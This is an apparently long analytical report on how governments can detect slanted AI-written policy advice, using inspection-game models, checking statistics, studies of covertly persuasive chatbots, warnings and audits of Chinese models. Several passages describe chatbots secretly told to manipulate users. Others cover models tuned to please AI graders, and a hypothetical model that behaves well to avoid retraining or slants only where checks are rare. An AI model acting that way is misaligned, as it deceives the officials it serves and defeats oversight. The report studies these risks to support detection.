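The prosecutor falsely accuses 43% of innocent defendants when there is no fact-checker, 57% when the checker has a 25% chance (q) of exposing a false accusation, and 86% when q is 50%. At 86%, he falsely accuses 60 of the 70 innocent people in every hundred defendants. The checker exposes 30 of these accusations and the judge convicts on the other 30, which is as many as she would without a checker, so her decisions are no better.

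The fact-checker starts to help once q exceeds four in seven, because by then the prosecutor is already accusing everyone. When q is 80%, the conviction rate falls from 60% to about 47%. Min and Ederer also found that if the advisor can commit only partly, better lie detection can leave the decision maker worse off.

A ministry could easily misread a rise in the number of errors its fact-checkers find, because the checkers may have improved, the advice may have become worse, or both. All these models also use a literal definition of a lie, so an advisor that slants a briefing by selecting true statements would never trigger the detector.

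### The inspection game

Exposure costs Min and Ederer's advisor nothing except the reader's belief in that message. The *inspection game* adds a penalty. Suppose slanting a brief gains the advisor g if the ministry misses it and costs the advisor L if the ministry catches it. If the ministry checks a share q of briefs, the advisor's expected gain from slant is

(1 − q)g − qL

The expected gain from slanting a brief is zero when the share of briefs checked is q = g/(g + L), where g is the gain if the slant goes undetected and L is the loss if it is caught. The ministry can deter slant by checking just over 10% of briefs if L is nine times g, but it has to check more than half if L equals g.

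These figures hold only if a check always detects slant. If it detects slant with probability r, the required rate becomes g/(r(g + L)). When L is nine times g, a check that detects half of slanted briefs doubles the required rate to 20%, and one that detects less than a tenth can't deter slant even if the ministry checks every brief.

The ministry also has to keep checking when it finds nothing, and it has little reason to. Suppose a check takes one day of work, and a slanted brief that gets through does as much harm as losing 50 days of work. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 2% of briefs are slanted. If the advice has been free of slant for a while, officials will conclude that checking wastes their time and stop. The advisor then gains from slanting again. In equilibrium, the advisor slants exactly 2% of briefs, the rate at which checking is just worthwhile, and the ministry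 checks 10%.

Changing the penalty or the cost of a check has surprising effects on this equilibrium:

| Penalty for slant | Cost of a check | Share of briefs the ministry checks | Share of briefs with slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 1 day | 10% | 2% |
| 19 times the gain | 1 day | 5% | 2% |
| 9 times the gain | half a day | 10% | 1% |

Cheaper checks reduce slant because the ministry is then willing to look for rarer problems, but a heavier penalty doesn't, because the ministry responds by checking less.

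A ministry that commits to checking slightly more than 10% of briefs, however clean they look, spends about a tenth of a day per brief and faces no slant. Without that commitment, it loses an average of one day per brief, because it either spends a day on a check or accepts a 2% chance of losing 50 days.

Lenders face a similar problem. Hvide and Leite's *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement* adapts Townsend's model to investors who can't commit to monitoring. Debt is still the best contract, but some borrowers default even though they could pay, and creditors sometimes let them. Hvide and Leite note that this fits the evidence on how borrowers and lenders behave.

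### How much a random sample can find

If 2% of briefs are slanted and the ministry checks 100 at random, the probability that the sample contains at least one slanted brief is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The ministry finds slant with this probability only if its checks always detect it, and checking the facts alone often misses it. Someone also has to return to the sources to see what the brief left out or played down. The next table shows how much this matters.

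| Share of slanted briefs a check recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 149 |
| 50% | 63% | 299 |
| 20% | 33% | 748 |

Finding no slant in a sample of briefs is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the checks catch every slanted brief, finding none in 100 shows only that the rate of slant is probably below 3%. If the checks catch only a fifth of slanted briefs, the same result is compatible with a rate of almost 15%.

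Reviewers may also flag honest briefs by mistake. If this happens to 3% of honest briefs, a sample of 100 will contain about three false alarms and two slanted briefs. The ministry would then need a second review before it accused anyone.

Checking briefs at random prevents an advisor from predicting which ones are safe to slant, but it is inefficient if slant appears on only one topic. Suppose 4% of briefs concern data centres and half of these are slanted, so a randomly chosen brief has a 2% chance of being slanted. Five checks on data-centre briefs, if they never miss slant, would have a 97% chance of finding at least one slanted brief. A ministry can keep checking a random sample of all briefs and add checks on the topics where the vendor has most to gain.

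### What a penalty means for an AI system

The inspection game applies fairly directly to a vendor that knows its AI system's advice is slanted and could remove the slant, because the vendor can lose its contract. Suppose slanted advice on data-centre rules is worth £1 million to a vendor whose contract is worth £9 million. A 10% chance of exposure removes the incentive to slant the advice. But if looser rules would be worth £100 million, the ministry would need a 92% chance of exposure, because the vendor can still lose only £9 million. The threat of losing the contract is therefore weakest on the decisions that matter most to the vendor.

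Occasional checks are more likely to reach a slanted brief when the vendor slants many of them. If the ministry checks one brief in a hundred at random and the vendor slants 100 briefs, there is a 63% chance that the ministry checks at least one of them. If the vendor slants a single decisive brief, the chance is 1%. The ministry should therefore check its most important briefs every time.

The model has no contract to lose. Its developer may be able to end the slant by retraining or withdrawing the model, but this is a repair that doesn't depend on deterrence. The threat of losing a contract can't deter a vendor from a slant it never noticed, though it gives the vendor a reason to look. An outsider who planted misleading documents for the model to retrieve loses nothing when the ministry punishes the vendor.

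The deterrence argument does hold in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of g for each slanted answer that gets past a checker and a penalty of L for each one the checker catches. If the checker catches more than a fraction g/(g + L) of slanted answers, their average reward is negative, and training tends to remove them. The model doesn't have to predict the penalty, because training adjusts its behaviour according to the average reward.

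Training a model on the results of checks can make slant harder to find. If the checker catches exaggerated numbers but misses selective evidence, training will discourage only the exaggeration. The briefs would then pass more checks without becoming more honest. A model with a goal that extended beyond the conversation might also behave well to avoid retraining, or slant its advice only where checks were rare. Nobody has documented either pattern in advice to a government.

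### Letting AI systems do the checking

AI systems could make checks much faster, which is the change that reduces slant in the inspection game. Suppose an AI check takes a tenth of a day instead of a full day. If it recognised slant as reliably as an analyst, the share of slanted briefs would fall from 2% to 0.2%. If it recognised only a fifth of slanted briefs, the share would still fall to 1%. But if it recognised only one in twenty, even checking every brief would not deter an advisor whose penalty for being caught was nine times its gain from slanting.

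A checker is most likely to miss a slant that it shares with the advisor. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built the oracles from models with a fixation, one on Italian food and another on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other fixation but was worse at detecting its own. Another 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern. The oracles examined internal activity rather than written advice, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for policy advice. It is still a good reason not to have a model's work checked by the same model or a close relative.

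A model that doesn't share the slant may still be a poor checker. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. These results are a reason not to assume that an AI check is as reliable as an analyst's, although the tests didn't measure whether the models could recognise slant.

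An advisor that knows which AI will check its advice can also tailor the advice to that checker. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect of a model trained with AI graders.

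### How well models judge work that is hard to verify

Whether a brief is slanted is often a matter of judgment, with no answer to look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make this kind of judgment about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

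They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

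Two of the models' weaknesses would matter for checking briefs. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An official can detect this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though their instructions warned against it. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. An AI checker with the same weakness might approve a brief with one-sided evidence because it answers the minister's question neatly.

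The scores make the gap between people and models look clearer than it is. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and their agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion and among those who were highly confident. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The study therefore doesn't show that an official working alone would beat an AI checker. It also measures agreement with experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

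Models do much better when results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures in other models, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. A ministry can rely more on AI checkers to recompute figures, match quotations to their sources and list the studies that a brief omits. Judging whether the omissions make the brief misleading is closer to what *TASTE* tests.

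An AI checker could also screen briefs for human reviewers, but a weak one saves them little work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 briefs are slanted, and a checker flags 60% of those and 40% of the honest ones. Reviewers would receive 404 briefs, of which 12 (3%) would be slanted, barely above the 2% they would find by choosing at random. A checker that flagged 90% of slanted briefs and 10% of honest ones would send them 116, of which 18 (about 16%) would be slanted.

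A ministry can estimate which kind of checker it has by planting deliberately slanted briefs. If the checker flags 30 out of 50, it catches about 60% of that kind of slant, give or take 14 points. The ministry should mix in honest briefs, since a checker that flagged everything would otherwise score perfectly. It should also plant several kinds of slant, including omissions, because a checker that catches exaggerated figures may still miss other kinds.

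## How well people notice slanted advice

Researchers test whether people notice slanted advice by giving them advice with a known slant, much as an AI checker can be tested with planted briefs. They record how much the advice influences readers and whether readers notice the slant. In most of the experiments with covertly slanted AI systems, only a minority noticed, and those who did weren't reliably less influenced by the advice. Telling readers the advisor's goal can halve its influence, though in some settings warnings have no measurable effect. Nearly all the participants were students or paid online volunteers, and there is much less evidence on civil servants.

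### Trust in laboratory advice games

Economists have tested the cheap-talk model by paying volunteers to play advisors (senders) and decision makers (receivers). Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers lost little by this trust because senders were more honest than predicted, and average earnings were very close to the theoretical prediction.

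*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) replicated the experiment with Taiwanese volunteers and found similar behavior. Play came closer to the equilibrium when the game had three possible states instead of five, so some of the extra honesty may be due to how hard the game is to think through.

Senders can also become less honest over time. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives advised one receiver at the same time. Both exaggerated from the start, and the exaggeration grew until communication began to break down. A receiver who had learned from the early rounds how much to discount the advice would have discounted it too little in later ones.

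People are also slow to draw conclusions about the advisor from the advice. In Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. They got advice from a computer that was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. If seven balls are green and the computer recommends blue, the chance that it is perfect falls from 50% to 38%. About half of the participants didn't change their opinion of the advisor, whatever it recommended. They generally followed the advice regardless of how good they thought the advisor was.

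The advisor in that experiment had no motives, so the result doesn't show whether people suspect bias. But to detect slant, people have to ask what a surprising recommendation implies about its source, and these participants did not.

### Readers who don't hold silence against the advisor

In theory, a reader should treat missing evidence as bad news, so an advisor should disclose almost everything. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the sender earned more when the guess was high.

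The senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the number was hidden. For example, if senders hide 1 and 2, the right guess for a hidden number is 1.5, but a receiver who infers nothing from the hiding guesses 3. The senders expected this mistake, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they benefited from hiding low numbers.

Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. A ministry rarely gets such feedback, because nobody tells it afterwards which studies a briefing left out. The laboratory task was also easier than reading a briefing, because the receivers knew that the sender had seen a number, whereas an official usually can't be sure that a missing study exists.

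### When advisors disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the usual remedy for biased advice, but an experiment found that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some of these advisors earned more when the estimate was high than when it was accurate.

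When the advisors had to disclose this incentive, their recommendations were about $4 higher than when they kept it secret. The estimators discounted the advice more, but by less than $3, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisors better off. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisors may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

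Later experiments qualified this result. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could still make people more likely to follow it, because refusing would imply that the advisor was corrupt. This pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A 2013 experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosing an advisor's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein then showed that advisors who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

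Much of the harm in these experiments came from the advisors' reaction, which a fixed AI model wouldn't have unless its training or instructions produced it. An official is also unlikely to worry about insulting a chatbot. The estimators' mistake is more likely to carry over to AI advice. They corrected too little even though they knew which way the advice leaned and had good reason to distrust it.

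### Assistants with a hidden slant

Research on slanted language models began with writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

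*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Most were unaware that the AI's suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The suggestions had more influence when people saw them while writing, as an official would when drafting a policy paper with an AI assistant, than when they read them as finished text, as in a briefing. This was partly because the writers included the biased points in their own text.

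*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a government decision. In one of its two tasks, 299 Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing a city budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They each proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

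Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the chatbot's politics, even when those were the opposite of their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

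In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% picked one. When a chatbot instructed to promote those books helped them choose, 61% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, 41% did.

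Hiding the aim therefore made the promoter less persuasive. Compared with the 20% baseline, the open promoter swayed 41 more people in a hundred, and the secretive one swayed 21 more. A slant that is harder to see may often be weaker too, but in this case the hidden slant still had about half the effect of the open one.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden aims in conversations about financial and emotional problems. They counted the participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked whether the chatbot had one. The table compares the share of people who noticed something in each experiment.

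| Study | Slanted AI system | How people reported slant | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Partisan chatbot | Answered a direct question | 54% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Chatbot that promoted books | Answered a direct question | 22% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The same, told to hide its aim | Answered a direct question | 15% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Financial advisor with a hidden aim | Mentioned it unprompted | 13% |
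| Sabour and colleagues | The same, equipped with manipulation tactics | Mentioned it unprompted | 29% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Emotional advisors with a hidden aim | Mentioned it unprompted | 8–10% |

These figures overstate how well people detect slant, because some people suspect any chatbot. In the budget study, participants chose between degrees of "yes" and "no", so 54% is close to what guessing would produce. As with AI checkers, a reader's suspicion is good evidence of slant only if that reader would rarely suspect a neutral system.

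The book experiment gives a rough idea of how common such false alarms are. Judging by Salvi and colleagues' detection scores, about 10% to 12% of people reported bias in the two versions where the sponsored books came first but nobody argued for them. Only slightly more people, 15%, suspected the secretive chatbot.

### Whether noticing protects the reader

People who recognised the partisan chatbot's bias moved toward it about as much as people who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and those who noticed the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were slightly less affected, but the evidence for this was also weak.

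The way the chatbots slanted their advice suggests why recognising the slant might not help. All three versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different things. The conservative one stressed safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed fairness and the needs of vulnerable residents. A reader can recognise such advice as one-sided but still have only that side's considerations in mind when deciding, because correcting for the slant requires thinking of what the chatbot left out.

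*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a browser tool that monitors conversations for manipulation. In an experiment with 150 people in five groups, warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share who followed the slanted recommendation from 71.7% to 53.7%. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of the manipulation but followed the recommendation just as often as others. With about 30 people in each group, these results are only suggestive.

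Learning about the slant after making a choice may do little to change people's minds. After choosing, participants in the book experiment could swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books. This was a mild test, since the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and many people may have liked the one they got. An official who learns that a recommendation came from a slanted system has more reason than these participants to reconsider, but may already have defended the decision in public.

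People are less likely to notice slanted advice when the advisor flatters them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who thought their advisor was more sycophantic also thought it was less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. An official flattered by an AI system is therefore likely to mistake its slant for good judgment.

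### Which warnings work

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI systems. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether labeling a chatbot as AI protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

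Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the instructions. The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a machine. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, as does any official who opens a chatbot.

A general warning can work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. This warning cut the chatbot's influence by 46%. Also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

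That last result is odd in light of the theory that readers need to know a bias's direction to correct for it. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. But the result fits the idea that warned readers resist the advice more, without working out how much to adjust for the bias.

The most detailed warnings had the largest effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that labels manipulative tactics as they occur and explains which hidden incentive they might serve. Among 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw the labels moved 78% less toward that aim.

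Some warnings didn't work. Telling people that the writing assistants were biased, whether before or after they used them, didn't reduce the bias's influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) found the same for chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 9.1 points even when people knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and any difference from the standard version was small enough to be due to chance.

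| Study | What readers learned | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The advisor is an AI | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim and its instructions | 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI systems may have motives and select facts | 46% |
| Smith and colleagues | Each tactic and hidden incentive, as it appears | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books are sponsored | 14%, within chance |
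| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | None found |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to persuade | None detected |

What readers can do with a warning depends on the setting. In a political argument, they can discount the chatbot's case and keep the view they already had. Someone choosing from a large catalogue has no prior view to rely on, and a "sponsored" label doesn't mean that a book is bad. With a writing assistant, the biased sentence is already in the text and is partly the user's own. The conspiracy chatbot gave readers relevant facts, which remain relevant even if readers know that the chatbot is being used to persuade them.

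This makes it hard to say how much a ministry would benefit from a warning that halves an AI system's influence. If the system pushes officials 10 points toward leniency, 5 points of slant remain after the warning. If the system is honest and its advice is right, the same warning may make decisions worse. The political experiments can't measure that harm, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. But Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI, and the conspiracy experiment suggests that sound evidence still persuades people who have been warned.

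The more specific disclosures also require someone who knows about the slant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. A vendor that had slanted its system on purpose would be unlikely to show users the instructions that did it, and a vendor that had done so by accident would have no such instructions to show. A ministry could put the general warning on every AI-written brief without knowing anything about the system, but staff who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

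### Strong persuasion in experiments

The effect of unnoticed slant depends on how much AI advice influences people. The largest effects come from experiments in which a chatbot openly argues a case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change the views of 6,923 volunteers, mostly on British policy questions. Conversations with the AI systems, which had a median length of 14 minutes, moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did.

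The AI's persuasive effect was 4.6 points larger than that of elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers. When volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. Other experiments also find large effects. In a study of 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

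The AI's advantage over people seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Asking for short briefs might not be enough, because in *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that used half as many words made only a third fewer claims and was about as persuasive as before. Limiting the number of claims might do more than limiting words, and it would also make the brief quicker to check.

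Readers were very poor at judging whether a persuader's claims were true. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly readers felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In a study of 3,996 Americans (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*), people rated a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that argued against it. Corrections afterwards reversed the effect, so a ministry that discovers slanted advice should tell everyone who read it.

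Most of the persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for a ministry that makes a decision within days of reading a brief.

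### Weak persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much smaller effects in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

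Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Paid participants receive it because the experiment requires them to. In ordinary use, most people may raise the topic only in passing or never. If a slanted conversation moved opinion by 10 points but only one user in ten had one, the average shift would be 1 point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

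An official who asks for a briefing on data-centre rules is more like the paid volunteer, because she raised the topic and her job requires her to read the answer. The covert chatbot also had to argue against opinions that people already held, whereas officials tend to ask about questions they haven't settled. The small effect in the field experiment is therefore more reassuring about elections than about AI advice to ministries.

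Maier and colleagues found no effect on behaviour. Some of their 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Of these, some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. People trusted the AI far more than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £26 with AI advice, £28 with human advice and £30 with none, differences small enough to be due to chance.

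This doesn't show that people can resist advice they trust, because the AI didn't push them to change their plans. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation it went along with the user, affirming the user's plan in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the human advisors. When it named a sum, the average was £37, close to the human advisors' £36.

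People who lack a plan may respond more to advice. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation hardly changed their understanding of the economy. They asked what to do and acted on the answer, as a hurried minister might do with a briefing.

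### Civil servants and other professionals

Officials might notice slant better than online volunteers do because they know their subject and answer for the result. The best-known test of how officials treat algorithmic advice is a set of three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. The researchers looked for *automation bias*, relying too much on a machine's advice despite warning signs, and *selective adherence*, following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert to help them make a personnel decision about teachers.

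In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants relied no more on the algorithm than on the expert. In the second, they were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. Neither bias appeared in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more wary because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

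This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether officials notice slant. The civil servants trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert, but they might have missed slant in advice from either. The scandal's effect may also fade, or not extend to a chatbot that writes fluent prose and has never been used to accuse parents.

Relying on professional judgment can also lead people to miss slant. In another experiment published in 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen showed 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these would probably notice a slant that contradicted their experience, but would be much less likely to notice one that matched it.

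Subject knowledge seems to offer some protection. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But training doesn't make readers immune, as shown by the medically trained participants who dropped correct answers after reading an AI analysis.

Time pressure probably makes slanted advice harder to notice. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on automation, much of it from aviation. They concluded that people monitor a machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't fix the problem. Teams also over-rely on decision aids, so having a second person check the advice doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

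Discussing the evidence with colleagues can help. In a study published in 2019, Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's former Department for International Development. The staff misread data more often when the correct reading went against their political leanings, even though their job was to follow the evidence. In a further experiment, discussion appeared to reduce some of the biases.

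Simply circulating a brief to more people helps less. Suppose each reader has a 15% chance of flagging a slanted brief and a 10% chance of flagging an honest one, roughly as with the secretive bookselling chatbot. If five colleagues read the brief independently, the chance that at least one flags it is 56% if it is slanted and 41% if it is honest.

A ministry could test its own staff by giving half of them a neutral brief and the other half a slanted version. It would do better to compare their decisions than to ask whether they noticed anything. If 15% of one group and 10% of the other flagged their brief as slanted, the ministry would need about 680 people in each group to detect the difference. If officials' choices have a standard deviation of 20 points and the slanted brief shifts the average by 10, about 63 in each group would be enough.

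## Testing the AI system itself for hidden slant

Readers often miss slant in a brief, but a ministry can also test the AI system that wrote it for hidden behaviours or objectives, which is called a *model audit*. Auditors can replay old cases, compare versions of the model, ask it the same question thousands of times and, if they have its files, examine its internal activity while it answers. None of this is possible with a human advisor. Audits work well when somebody already suspects a particular slant, such as in a Chinese model's answers about Taiwan, but they are much less reliable at finding one that nobody has thought of.

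### Changing the facts in the question

Decision makers can use repeated questions to test whether a system's stated reasons are its real ones. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes a two-part test. Suppose an AI system recommends a strictness of 50 and gives high compliance costs as the reason. First, someone who has seen only the record of that advice predicts what the system would recommend if those costs were halved. The ministry then gives the same version of the model both the original question and the changed one, without showing it the record.

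If the stated reason is right, the recommendation should rise when compliance costs fall. If it stays at 50, something else is holding it down. That could be slant or a poor explanation, but either way the official knows not to rely on the stated reason.

Unlike paired prompts, which change who is asking, this test changes the evidence, so it can expose a system that recommends light regulation to everyone whatever the facts. Like paired prompts, it can't expose a system that responds correctly to costs but always recommends 10 points too little.

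The ministry needs the exact model version to run such a test, and a vendor may have withdrawn it. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are downloadable, the ministry can keep a copy, but the tester still has to run it correctly. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it first reproduced one of the developer's own benchmark results to rule out configuration errors, according to its parent standards institute, NIST.

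### Official tests of Chinese models

CAISI has also measured political slant. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% when they were in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores aren't comparable with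 the earlier ones.

Kimi's slant therefore depended largely on language, and a ministry that tested the model only in English would have missed most of it. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, describes a test of three other Chinese chatbots, using over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in which questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as those in Mandarin. A ministry should test a system in every language its staff use with it.

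*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in 60% of their responses to prompts about false pro-Beijing claims. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard also tested ten Western models, but on only two of the ten claims, and nearly all of them contradicted both. Meta's Llama failed once.

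In the test of three chatbots, DeepSeek refused to answer most often. An official can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but she gets no such signal from a fluent answer that presents one government's position as settled fact.

### Slant in American models

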